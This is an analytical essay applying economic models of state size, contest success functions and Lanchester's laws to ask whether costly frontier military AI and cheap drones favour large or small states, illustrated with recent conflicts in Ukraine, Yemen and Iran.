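Alesina and Spolaore concede that they leave out alliances, so their model doesn't capture the temptation for small members to rely on a large member's spending. They suggest that each "country" could represent a group of allies, but add that the comparison no longer holds once allies have to bargain over who pays.

Spolaore later compared alliances with mergers in the setting with three equal states, two of which agree not to attack each other. Those two can also pool their weapons against the third while each sets its own budget, or they can form a political union with a single budget. If the land between each pair of states is worth 1, the results are as follows.

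| Arrangement between two of the three states | Weapons per member | Share of land disputed with the third state | Consumption per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Non-aggression pact | 0.22 | 1/3 | 0.61 |
| Military alliance | 0.11 | 1/3 | 0.72 |
| Political union | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.75 |

The alliance gives its members the same protection as the pact for half the money. Its members still buy too few weapons, because each ignores the benefit of its spending to the other. The union corrects this and leaves its members slightly richer, but they must share a government. If union is the only alternative to independence, it is worth having as long as each member's loss from the disagreements it creates is less than 1/4 of the value of the disputed land. Once an alliance is available, the limit drops to 1/36. If the two populations would compete for control of the union's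 policies, the effort they spend competing increases the loss from any given disagreement by half.

So small polities can get most of the military benefit of size without merging. Whether that holds for frontier AI depends on how allies divide the fixed cost. To extend Spolaore's example, suppose each independent state would pay a fixed cost Φ, while a union would pay it once and charge each member half. If allies can also split Φ, the union's advantage over the alliance stays at 1/36. If each ally has to develop its own system, the advantage grows by Φ/2, which makes it more than four times as large when Φ is 0.2.

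AI seems easier to share than most weapons, because a supplier can give an ally a copy of a model and still keep its own. But if alliance members can get copies freely, none of them has much reason to help pay for development. The largest member will probably pay, since the cost is such a small part of its economy, and decide what the others receive.

Buying from a supplier can remove the size advantage in the same way. A buyer that pays per drone or terminal faces mostly a marginal cost, which has no effect on borders in the model. Even at a very high price, a small country would have no reason to merge with a neighbour that paid the same price per unit. The model leaves out the supplier's power to cut a customer off. Buyers also still have some fixed costs, such as training officers to use the system.

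### When rulers or traders draw the borders

People in the model set borders by voting. Nobody has to belong to a country against their will, and any country affected by a proposed border change can veto it. Alesina and Spolaore accept that this is unrealistic in a world of widespread conflict. The published version, *Conflict, Defense Spending, and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2006), examines dictatorships as well as democracies.

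In the dictatorship variant, as Spolaore describes it, each ruler tries to maximise revenue after costs but must keep some fraction of the population above a minimum standard of living to prevent a revolt. The smaller that fraction, the less the ruler cares that distant subjects dislike the government, and the larger states become. Democratisation makes states smaller, but it affects borders less in a violent world, where defence dominates. Conflict also affects borders less in a democratic world.

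Adding Φ would probably enlarge dictatorships too. A ruler has the same reason as a voter to spread the cost over more taxpayers, and fewer reasons not to. The ruler could also take territory whose inhabitants would never have voted to join. But this variant still treats conflict as a contest over resources, so it cannot show what happens when a state with frontier systems wants all the land of a state without them. That requires a model in which force can eliminate a state.

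Other models explain the size of states without defence. *A Linear Model of Geopolitics* (Li and Zhang, 2026) also places people along a line, but they form states to trade. Goods move without cost inside a state, while trade beyond its border gets more expensive with distance. Larger states save on trade but cost more to govern. When foreign trade becomes cheaper, the home market matters less and states shrink, unless people also become more willing to share a government.

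Li and Zhang reach the opposite conclusion about democracy. In their model, landowners draw the borders and bear the costs of governing, while workers gain from a larger home market without sharing those costs, so giving workers a say makes states larger. Whether democracy enlarges or shrinks states seems to depend on who bears the costs of governing, so neither result is a safe basis for predicting how regimes would respond to Φ.

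Open markets help a small country support itself and let it buy AI chips, models and weapons that it could not develop. If governments restrict trade in these products, a small country loses both advantages. Spolaore also finds that trade, conflict and borders can reinforce one another. With the same technology and preferences, the world could settle into many small, open and relatively peaceful states, or into a few large, closed and hostile blocs. Expectations could then matter as much as costs, because governments that prepare for a world of rival AI blocs may help create one.

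### What happened after nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for an expensive military technology that only a few states could develop. The political scientist John Herz argued in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) that these weapons were making the territorial state obsolete because its borders could no longer protect the people inside. He retracted part of this argument in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968).

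By then dozens of new states had appeared. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, according to its *UN Member States on the Record*. Membership exaggerates the increase because some old states joined late, such as Andorra, Monaco and San Marino in the early 1990s. Over the longer run, many states have also disappeared. *States and their international relations since 1816* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) counts 482 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2016, well over half of which are now gone. Still, the number of states clearly rose after 1945, when the extended model with a universal Φ would have predicted a fall.

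The model's own explanation for the increase is that the danger of conflict declined. Nuclear weapons may have contributed by making war between great powers suicidal. But for the number of countries to grow from 51 to 193, (g − pe)/2K must rise fourteen-fold, even if nuclear weapons cost nothing. With g and K unchanged, that means pe was at least 93 percent of g in 1945 and is close to zero today. The timing also fits only part of the increase. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up after the Cold War ended, as Alesina and Spolaore would expect, but many more states became independent during the Cold War.

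*Membership*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the great majority of the 140 states that joined the United Nations between 1945 and 2006 as former colonial territories. The dictatorship variant fits these cases better than the voting one. An empire could be larger than its subjects wanted as long as its rulers could ignore most of them, and it shrank when they no longer could. This has little to do with the cost of weapons. Because of these empires, the world of 1945 was not at the voting equilibrium, so the later increase in the number of states is a weak test of how voters respond to fixed costs.

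Decolonisation created the new states, but it doesn't explain why they survived. One reason they did is that most of them never paid for nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them today. Some of the others, including most members of NATO, rely on an American guarantee, which is an extreme way of sharing the fixed cost. But many new states in Africa and Asia survived with neither the weapons nor a guarantee, partly because nuclear weapons are of little use in a border dispute, where a threat to destroy a city is hard to believe.

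Statehood also became more attractive. In the Global Observatory's *Why is Statehood So Popular?* (2014), Tanisha Fazal and Ryan Griffiths identify 403 secessionist movements between 1816 and 2011. Fewer than nine were active in an average year before 1945, compared with 51 afterwards. To explain the increase, they point to the norm against conquest, the principle of self-determination, open trade and foreign aid. A small state such as Singapore can attract international finance, and recognised states can borrow from the International Monetary Fund, which the breakaway region of Somaliland cannot. In the model, trade and aid make a small state less costly to run, and the norm against conquest reduces what it can lose in a conflict.

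The norm against conquest holds that no state may take another's territory by force. In *The Prohibition of Annexations and the Foundations of Modern International Law*, Brunk and Hakimi regard it as a foundation of the whole legal system because it settles which government has authority where. The norm also brought the world closer to the model's assumption that a defeated state loses only the matter in dispute. If conquerors cannot keep what they take, that assumption holds, and doing without the best weapons becomes a tolerable risk.

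It is harder to establish how much the norm itself achieved. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) gives two kinds of explanation for the decline of conquest. One is technological: industry and services made land less important to wealth, and modern war made taking it more expensive. The other is political, and includes the norm, American leadership, open trade and the spread of democracy. Both could be true. The political conditions are all under strain, but the technological ones should last until the sources of wealth and military power change again, which AI might cause.

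Scholars also disagree about how far conquest has declined. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 for the book *Taking Territory*. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), large conquests have become rarer, but states still seize small areas and then try to avoid a war over them. This pattern is less reassuring for small states than for large ones, because an area that would be a minor loss to a large state might be the whole of a small one.

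### Which of these protections would carry over to AI

Decolonisation will not happen again on the same scale, because few large colonies are left. But the difficulty of ruling people who refuse to cooperate, which made decolonisation possible, would still limit the size of states unless AI made control much easier. There is also no good reason yet to expect frontier AI to make war between great powers suicidal, as nuclear weapons did. If it doesn't, p could rise at the same time as Φ.

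Doing without frontier AI would probably be riskier. It can help with targeting, planning and cyberattacks in small wars as well as large ones, so a country that lacks it could be at a disadvantage in every dispute. The cost also recurs, because a frontier model is surpassed within a year or two, whereas a nuclear warhead of an old design can still deter an attack. But a country that falls behind should still be able to afford older AI capabilities, since their price drops so quickly.

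Allies should find it easier to share the cost of military AI than the cost of nuclear weapons. A state that gives an ally a nuclear bomb creates another nuclear power, but it can offer access to an AI model and withdraw it later. That makes the state more willing to share but leaves the ally less secure than it would be with its own system. Trade would also help spread the cost, as long as the countries that make chips and models are willing to sell them.

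The norm against conquest does not depend on any particular weapon, so it could protect a state without frontier AI as it has protected states without nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that the norm has been highly resilient, even though Russia's unconvincing legal arguments for invading Ukraine have damaged the wider prohibition on force. Monica Hakimi is more worried, because governments increasingly doubt that the United States would defend existing borders (Columbia Law School, *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*).

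Schultz gives a reason to think most borders would still hold. About 80 percent of pairs of neighbouring states either have never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago, and long-settled borders rarely come into dispute again. Another 7 percent, or 24 pairs, have an active dispute that has involved military force in the past two decades. A gap in frontier AI would be most dangerous to the weaker state in those pairs, where a government already wants territory and may be waiting for the means to take it.

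## Contest models: when cheaper force favours the stronger side

In the size-of-states model, cheaper weapons made no difference because all countries were equally strong, but most rivals are unequal. Suppose two neighbours dispute a territory, and one can afford 60 units of force while the other can afford 40. Contest models predict how much that lead helps the stronger side, and whether it helps more when both sides can buy force more cheaply.

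### Decisiveness

The most common contest success function is the ratio formula. If the two sides' forces are F₁ and F₂, the first side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, is

F₁ᵐ/(F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ).

The exponent m is decisiveness, and the outcome of a 60:40 split of force depends heavily on it.

| Decisiveness, m | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
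| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |

As m approaches zero, each side's chance of winning approaches one half, whatever the size of its force. As m grows very large, the bigger force becomes certain to win. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, call conflicts with a low m noisy because luck has more influence on the result.

### When rivalry can last without a ruler

Hirshleifer uses "anarchy" for any situation in which rivals hold resources by their own strength, with no authority above them. Examples include relations between states and gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago. In his model, anarchy lasts only if the decisiveness parameter m is low and every rival still has enough income to survive.

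The value of m can determine whether the stronger side's lead grows or shrinks. Suppose each side's share of the prize in one round becomes its force in the next, and the stronger side starts with 60 percent. If m is 2, its share rises to 69 percent, then 84, then 96. If m is 0.5, its share falls to 55 percent, then 53, then 51. The dividing line here is exactly 1, but real rivals seldom stake everything they have in each round. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006) places the breakdown point in Hirshleifer's model somewhat above 1.

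In Hausken's own model, each rival is a group whose members would each rather let the others fight. This reluctance restrains the groups enough that their rivalry can last even when m is high. If machines replaced the reluctant fighters, that restraint would presumably weaken. Hausken also finds that fewer groups can coexist when fighting is cheaper.

Expensive frontier systems instead make the survival condition harder to meet. A polity with an income of 40 that pays 30 for such a system has 10 left. If its people need 15 to live, it can't stay in the competition, however low m is.

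### Why the poorer side may fight harder

A richer state may not use all of its wealth to fight. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) points out that poorer rivals often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have more reason to put their resources into fighting.

The university lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* work through a version in which m is 1 and each side chooses how much of its budget to spend. If the prize is worth 100 and the budgets are 60 and 40, each side spends 25 and they split the prize evenly. That is 42 percent of the richer side's budget and 63 percent of the poorer side's. If the richer side spent another 10, it would win only about 8 more.

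The paradox disappears when the prize is worth 250 or more, because both sides then spend everything and the division returns to 60:40. Fixed budgets of 60 and 40 therefore describe a war for survival better than a dispute over a border province. According to Hirshleifer, the richer side also pulls further ahead if decisiveness is high enough.

### When every unit gets cheaper

If a unit of force costs c, a budget of B buys B/c units. With budgets B₁ and B₂, the ratio formula becomes

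(B₁/c)ᵐ/((B₁/c)ᵐ + (B₂/c)ᵐ) = B₁ᵐ/(B₁ᵐ + B₂ᵐ).

The cost c cancels out of the ratio of the two forces. Cutting it from 1 to 0.25 raises the forces from 60 and 40 to 240 and 160, but the ratio is still three to two, so neither side's chances change at any value of m. The same is true when the sides choose their budgets. In the lecture-note example, each still spends 25 and gets four times as many weapons.

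The costs cancel only if they fall equally for both sides. If unit cost falls to 0.25 for the weaker side alone, the weaker side has 160 units against 60, and the stronger side's share drops from 60 to 27 percent (with m at 1). Something like this can happen when a rich military keeps using expensive weapons against cheap ones, such as Patriot interceptors against Shahed drones.

Other contest models depend on the gap between the two forces instead of their ratio. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposes the difference formula, in which the first side's chance of winning is

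1/(1 + exp(−k(F₁ − F₂))).

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and k measures how much each unit of the lead counts. The next table uses k = 0.05, m = 1, and budgets of 60 and 40.

| Unit cost | Forces | Stronger side, ratio formula | Stronger side, difference formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 120 and 80 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 240 and 160 | 60% | 98% |

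The stronger side's lead in money stays at 20, but its lead in units grows from 20 to 80. Under the difference formula, an equal fall in cost for both sides therefore makes the stronger side almost certain to win.

Cheaper force can also start a conflict that would not otherwise have happened. In the ratio formula, two rivals can't both stay unarmed, because either could win the whole prize with even the smallest force. In the difference formula, a small force brings only a small advantage, so both may decide that weapons aren't worth buying. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that cutting the cost of a unit of force to a quarter has the same effect as quadrupling the prize's value.

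Suppose that k is again 0.05, and that one side values a territory at 80 and the other at 20. When a unit costs 1, neither side arms and each has an even chance of winning. When a unit costs 0.25, the side that cares more buys about 53 units. The other side's best choice is to buy none, although this leaves it with only a 7 percent chance. If the cost falls to 0.1, buying none is no longer its best choice. It could now overwhelm its rival by buying 114 units for about 11, and win a territory it values at 20. Cheaper force thus leads first to domination by the side that cares more, and then to renewed fighting. Ewerhart concludes that advances in weaponry often drive conflict and only occasionally resolve it.

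### Adding a cost of entry

Suppose each side must pay 30 for a frontier system before it can field any force. Budgets of 60 and 40 then become 30 and 10. The ratio formula gives the stronger side a share of 75 percent instead of 60 when m is 1, and 90 percent instead of 69 when m is 2. The stronger side's share rises faster as the entry cost approaches the weaker side's whole budget. With m at 1, an entry cost of 10 adds less than 3 percentage points to that share, while an entry cost of 40 leaves the weaker side with no money for forces.

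In the difference formula, subtracting 30 from both budgets leaves the gap at 20, so the stronger side's chance stays at 73 percent. The higher fixed cost that AI brings therefore helps the stronger side only in the ratio formula, and the lower marginal cost helps it only in the difference formula. Neither change helps the weaker side in either formula, as long as both sides face the same costs and both pay them.

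An entry cost can also undo the paradox of power. With a prize of 100 and no entry cost, the two sides split the prize evenly. If entry costs 30, the poorer side, which has 40 to spend, has only 10 left for weapons. It can then expect to win about 32, less than the 40 it would spend, so it does better to stay out, and the richer side takes the whole prize.

The weaker side may do best to fight without the frontier system, if it can. Suppose the system makes each unit of force three times as effective and only the stronger side buys it. The stronger side then has the equivalent of 90 units against 40, which gives it a 69 percent share when m is 1. If the weaker side also bought the system, it would have only 10 units left against 30, and its share would fall from 31 to 25 percent. Buying would increase its share only if the system made force more than four times as effective.

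### Which formula suits automated force

Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference formula suited wars with places to hide, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. In such wars, a side that does not fight may still keep something, because the winner has to find the spoils and carry them off.

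Automation brings war closer to the conditions for the ratio formula in some ways, because drones and cheap sensors make it harder to hide and machines don't get tired. Jamming and decoys have the opposite effect. If automation does favour the ratio formula, entry costs matter more than the price of each drone.

The difference formula also handles changes in scale badly. It gives an army of 100 facing an army of 80 the same advantage as an army of 1,000,100 facing one of 1,000,080. Ewerhart notes that several economists have proposed modified versions for this reason. A fall in unit cost is such a change in scale. The jump from 73 to 98 percent assumes that each unit of the lead counts as much after the forces have quadrupled as it did before. If each counts only a quarter as much, the stronger side stays at 73 percent.

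The size of a lead could matter in itself if there are many targets and each additional drone can destroy another target. But targets, pilots and radio channels are all limited. If neither side could use more than 160 drones at once, cutting the unit cost to 0.25 would make the two sides equal, because the stronger side's other 80 drones would be idle. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* finds a related pattern, in which rising investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

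### Lanchester's laws

A small lead in numbers may give a large advantage if the larger force can concentrate its fire. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester described this with a pair of equations. In the version for aimed fire, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still fighting.

Suppose 60 drones that can fire repeatedly face 40 of the same type, and each destroys a tenth of an enemy drone per hour. In the first hour, the larger force destroys 6 and loses 4, leaving 56 against 34. After two hours, the count is about 53 against 28. The smaller force shrinks faster, so it does less damage each hour, which preserves more of the larger force to attack what is left. If they fight to the end, the larger side loses only about 15 drones while destroying all 40. The number of survivors is

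√(60² − 40²) ≈ 45.

This is the square law, in which a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Vandenbroucke (2023) explains in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* that better units destroy more of the enemy, while additional units do that and also spread the enemy's fire more thinly. Each of the 40 drones would have to be 2.25 times as effective to match the 60.

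In Lanchester's equations the smaller force always loses, and Hirshleifer treats them as the limiting case of the ratio formula in which m is infinite. The square in Lanchester's law therefore does not mean that m is 2, which would still give the smaller force a 31 percent chance of winning.

If costs fall equally for both sides, the same side still wins and keeps the same share of its force. With 240 drones against 160, the winner still keeps about three-quarters, but it now has 179 drones left for its next opponent instead of 45. An entry cost has a much larger effect. If each side first pays an entry cost of 30, 30 drones face 10, and the winner loses only 6 percent of its force instead of 25 percent. A government that expects such small losses has less reason to hold back.

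Lanchester's other equation describes unaimed fire, such as shelling an area where the enemy is hiding. Extra units on one side then give the other side more to hit, so strength grows only in proportion to numbers. In a fight to the end between 60 units and 40, this linear law leaves the larger side with 20 survivors.

Coordination can determine which of the two laws applies. If 60 drones each pick one of 40 targets at random and never miss, they will hit only 31 targets on average, because many drones will pick the same one. If software assigns the targets, 40 drones can hit all 40 and leave 20 in reserve. Software that assigns targets during combat could therefore raise decisiveness without improving any individual drone.

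A war also depends on how fast each side replaces its losses. Vandenbroucke adds a steady flow of new weapons to Lanchester's equations. If both sides' weapons are equally good, the winner is the side with the higher total of

starting force + (daily production ÷ enemy units that each unit destroys per day).

Suppose each unit destroys 0.1 enemy units a day, and the state with the higher total wins, where the total is its starting force plus its daily production divided by that rate. A state that starts with 40 units and builds 5 a day has a total of 90, so it beats a state that starts with 60 and builds 2 a day, whose total is 80. If each unit destroys 0.5 a day instead, the totals are 50 and 64, and the state with the larger starting force wins. More lethal weapons leave less time for production to matter, which would favour the state with the larger stockpile when the war begins.

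### Why numbers may count for less

Lanchester's equations assume that a unit keeps firing until the enemy destroys it. A one-way attack drone can attack only once, so the benefit of survival applies to the crews that launch drones and the factories that build them. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, compares drones with missiles, which arrive in salvos. In missile combat, the naval researcher Wayne Hughes found, a weaker fleet can destroy a stronger one if it spreads out its ships, fires first and launches more missiles than the stronger fleet can intercept.

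Concentrating a force can also make it easier to find and destroy. In Ukraine, according to Davis, troops who gather within range of cheap drones attract fire, so they have to approach in small groups, come together briefly to take a position and then disperse. Davis thinks Lanchester's laws still apply during that short period, but only after the attacker has suppressed the enemy's sensors and drones. Terrain can also limit concentration. If a valley has room for only 40 units, a force of 60 has to keep 20 in reserve and starts on equal terms with a force of 40.

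Countermeasures can quickly reduce the value of a large stockpile. Davis reports that both sides in Ukraine have often adapted to each other's innovations in less than twelve weeks. If an enemy learns to jam one model of drone, every drone of that model may become less useful at once. The side with the larger stockpile then stands to lose more, unless it can update the drones' software quickly or has bought several types.

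Skill can offset numbers as well. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, cited in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009), argues that how armies use their forces can make numerical superiority almost irrelevant. The military analyst Trevor Dupuy compared 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943 and 1944 and found that the Germans consistently fought more effectively. Germany still lost the war. AI might reduce the advantage of skill, since every copy of a model has the same ability. If both sides can get similar models, numbers should count for more.

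### How well the models fit real battles

Analysts have tried Lanchester's equations on individual battles, including Gettysburg, Iwo Jima and Kursk. Vandenbroucke applies them to the whole Pacific War and finds that a version with few parameters closely reproduces the tonnage of ships each side lost. This gives some support to the general picture of war as attrition, but it is only one war between industrial navies, and fitting past losses is easier than forecasting correctly. The Dupuy Institute, which researches past combat, says that modellers often check whether combat models run as intended but much less often test them against real battles.

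There is also little evidence on whether the ratio or the difference formula fits better. Jia and Skaperdas report that Hwang found the ratio formula fitted seventeenth-century European wars. The main data set on battles can't be used to compare the formulas for the Second World War, because it records only the ratio of the two sides' strength and the difference formula needs actual numbers. Hirshleifer saw some support for the difference formula in Dupuy's work, in which extra force brought the greatest gains when the two sides were nearly equal. But a ratio formula with a high m has almost the same property, so Dupuy's work doesn't show which formula is better.

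The same data set of major battles from 1600 to 1989 gives a rough idea of decisiveness. Rotte and Schmidt (2002), whose results Jia and Skaperdas reproduce, used it to estimate what made attackers more likely to win. Increasing the ratio of attackers to defenders by one, for example from 2:1 to 3:1, raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. Better leadership raised it by 45 points and better intelligence by 26, while better technology had no detectable effect. Historians rated leadership after they knew who had won, which may exaggerate its importance, although other research suggests that this bias is not severe.

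In the ratio formula, an effect of 5 points corresponds to an m of roughly 0.5, well below the level at which Hirshleifer expected rivalry to break down. The true m could be higher, because commanders may send more troops to the battles they expect to be hardest, which would make extra troops look less useful than they are.

Most of these battles lasted no more than a day, and small advantages add up over a war. With m at 0.5, a side with 60 percent of the force has a 55 percent chance of winning each battle. If a war consists of 25 equally important battles and whichever side wins most of them wins the war, the stronger side has about a 69 percent chance of winning the war, the same as in a single contest with m at 2. So m can be low in each battle and high over the war, especially if cheap drones let armies fight many more battles before either side runs out of weapons.

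## Attack, defence and whether small polities can hold out

The contest models treat both sides' forces alike, but a small polity only has to keep what it has. The case that AI will help it do so rests on three premises: almost anyone can get cheap, precise weapons, these weapons let a weak side deny territory to a strong one or impose heavy losses on it, and denial is enough to stay independent.

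More than 90 countries and numerous non-state groups operate drones, and over half are developing or buying armed models, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. But a drone force also needs a supply chain, a workshop, skilled operators and people who can change radio frequencies when the enemy jams them, as the technology writer Austin Vernon points out in *Austin Vernon on drones (from my email)*. Vernon thinks this favours motivated groups, even nominally weak ones, over complacent ones. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have each made tens of thousands to millions of drones a year since 2022, according to Horowitz and Kahn. All three have tens of millions of people, so their success is weak evidence of what a country of one million could build.

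### When more force on both sides helps the defender

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe ask what happens when both sides build up their forces together. In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike anywhere along a front and the defender can't predict where. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker needs a larger force at the point it attacks. But only so many units can fight in one place before they get in each other's way.

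Suppose the front has ten points, the attacker must outnumber the defender by two to one to break through at any of them, and each side can use at most 100 units at one point. The defender does best to spread its force evenly, and the attacker does best to send the full 100 units to as many points as it can. If each side has 100 units, the defender puts 10 at every point and the attacker sends all 100 to one of them. The attacker loses 20 units overcoming the 10 defenders there, and the other 80 get through.

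| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Units that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

As both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because it has more units to send through thinly held points. Once the defender has enough units to hold every point, the attacker can no longer find a gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this stage defensive saturation. A much more complex model by Stephen Biddle and others, with several dozen parameters, gives the same pattern.

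The Second World War offers an example of each stage. France fortified much of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany attacked through the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed it. In 1944 the Allies tricked Germany into spreading its troops along the French coast, then concentrated their own in Normandy, where one beach became congested. If both sides had had far more troops, Germany could have defended every plausible landing site, and the Allies would have had little room to land their extra troops. If both had had far fewer, the Allies might not have landed enough to achieve anything.

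### What saturation requires of a small state

A small state will have fewer units than its attacker. Suppose it can spend 100 and the attacker 300, and the price of a unit falls equally for both.

| Unit cost | Small state's units | Attacker's units | Units that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 600 | 360 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 1,500 | 0 |

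In the ratio formula, an equal fall in cost made no difference to either side. Here it first makes the small state's position worse and then makes it safe. With 500 units, the small state can hold out against an attacker of any size, because it has 50 defenders at each point and the attacker has room for only 100. It doesn't need to match the attacker's army, only to cover its own front. The number of units it needs is

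(points on the front × maximum force at a point) ÷ ratio needed to break through.

A state that can't reach this number may be better off if force stays expensive. When the unit cost falls from 1 to 0.5, the small state doubles its army, but the force that breaks through also grows by half. It would do better to change the other terms in the formula. If fortifications raised the required ratio from two to four, 250 units would be enough. Sensors might help even more, since the attacker's advantage depends on surprise. A defender that can see where the attacker is gathering doesn't have to guard every point equally.

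AI could also raise the number of units the small state needs. If software let twice as many drones operate in the same space, the state would need 1,000 units instead of 500. Long-range drones add points to defend, because every airfield and power station in the country becomes a possible target.

Small states also have more border to defend per taxpayer. If two countries have the same shape and population density, and one has a quarter of the other's area, the smaller one has half as much border. It needs half as many units to hold all of that border but has only a quarter as many taxpayers, so each taxpayer pays twice as much for defence. An island or a country with a single hostile neighbour may escape this problem.

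### Software flaws and missiles

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker wants "zero days", flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently. If each finds 10, the defender will have missed about 9 of the attacker's. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25 usable flaws, but if each finds 90, the attacker again has only about 9. AI that finds flaws more cheaply should therefore help attackers until defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. The defender also benefits if both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws.

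A small state is better placed to defend its software than a land border. The "defender" in this model is everyone who wants the flaws fixed, so a small state that runs the same software as the rest of the world benefits from repairs that others pay for. It is more exposed when it runs software that few others use, such as the control system of its own power grid.

Missile attacks may never reach the stage that favours defence. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, with an 80 percent chance of stopping it. If the attacker fires 100 missiles, about 20 get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, the percentage stays the same, but about 200 missiles get through and the damage grows tenfold. If the defender still has only 100 interceptors when 1,000 missiles arrive, about 920 get through. Firing more interceptors at each missile would help, but Garfinkel and Dafoe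 doubt that a ship could create a solid wall of them, since they would interfere with one another.

Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover over a target, coordinate closely and attack several intruders in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider saturation plausible here but far from certain. Long-range attack drones such as the Shahed currently seem closer to the missile case. Horowitz and Kahn report that defenders in Ukraine often shoot down up to 80 percent of them. At that rate, 200 would still get through if Russia launched 1,000 in a day.

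### What weaker sides have achieved

In recent wars, weaker sides have used cheap weapons to deny the enemy territory or sea routes and to punish it, which means inflicting harm until it gives up, but they have conquered very little.

| Case | What the weaker side achieved | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's front line | Denial along most of the front | Every kind except ground forces |
| Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers | Punishment, and the loss of several bombers | Carried out by Ukraine itself |
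| Houthi attacks on shipping | Partial denial of a sea route, and punishment | Iranian weapons |
| Iran against the United States | Denial of a strait, and punishment | Mostly its own weapons |
| Taiwan | None yet; it plans to deny a landing | American weapons, no treaty guarantee |

Ukraine's front line is the best evidence for denial. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) gives estimates from the Institute for the Study of War that Russian forces took about 140 square kilometres in October 2026 and lost 167. For November, the institute estimates a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*), which leaves a net loss of about 7 over the two months. Ukraine's General Staff counts more than 122,000 Russians killed or seriously wounded in the same period,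 although it has an obvious reason to count generously. Even the direction of movement is uncertain, because Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, lists November as a month in which Russia lost territory overall and reports that Ukraine regained 88 square kilometres.

Drones have much to do with this. Ukraine uses about 10,000 small ones a day, according to another Hoover Institution essay, which calls drones "a tool of denial, not of control". They can stop an assault, but retaking and holding ground requires soldiers and armoured vehicles. Ukraine's commander-in-chief says its forces retook more than 1,200 square kilometres in 2026 (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian forces have reclaimed over 1,200 square kilometers in 2026*, 2026). That is a substantial achievement for the weaker army, but only about 0.2 percent of the country.

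Ukraine is also an odd example of a small polity. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay on the human side of unmanned war, notes that it is the second-largest country in Europe and that its allies have supplied every type of aid except ground forces. Its success shows that a weaker country with a large population and a great deal of help can deny territory to a stronger one, but it doesn't show that a country lacking either could do the same.

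The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* describes how Ukraine struck Russia's bombers in June 2025 with drones smuggled deep into Russia in cargo trucks. The drones' software had been trained to recognise Tu-95 bombers and their weakest points from photographs of a decommissioned one in a Ukrainian museum. The drones flew autonomously until human pilots took over, and they destroyed several bombers, some as far away as Siberia. The attack punished Russia and reduced its ability to bomb Ukraine, but the front line did not move and the attrition there continued as before.

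Denial has required even less at sea. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of north-western Yemen, attacked more than 100 merchant ships between late 2023 and mid-2025 and sank four. Many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead. The Houthis had no substantial navy, but they had a coast beside a narrow strait and a supply of Iranian missiles and drones. American airstrikes failed to defeat them, and The New Atlantis judges a ground operation prohibitively expensive.

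Iran did the same on a larger scale after the United States and Israel attacked it in late February 2026. With drones, missiles and mines, it closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil, to nearly all traffic. Boot, in *Was It Worth It?*, counts twenty damaged American bases and 42 lost or damaged aircraft by June. The United States had also fired more than half of its Patriot missiles. Iran suffered far more, with over 3,375 dead against 13 American troops, and some estimates put the cost of rebuilding at $300 billion. But its government survived, and Clingendael's *America and Israel against Iran* (2026) attributes the first ceasefire to the mounting costs Iran imposed.

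Iran could not keep enemy aircraft out of its airspace. Analysts disagree about what the bombing achieved. The Hoover Institution essay describes Iran's arsenal as significantly degraded, while Boot thinks most of its drones and missiles survived. The United States fought mainly from the air and sea, so the war is weak evidence on whether cheap weapons could have stopped an invading army. It does show that the strongest military power couldn't simply impose its demands on a much weaker one, at least with what it was willing to spend and risk.

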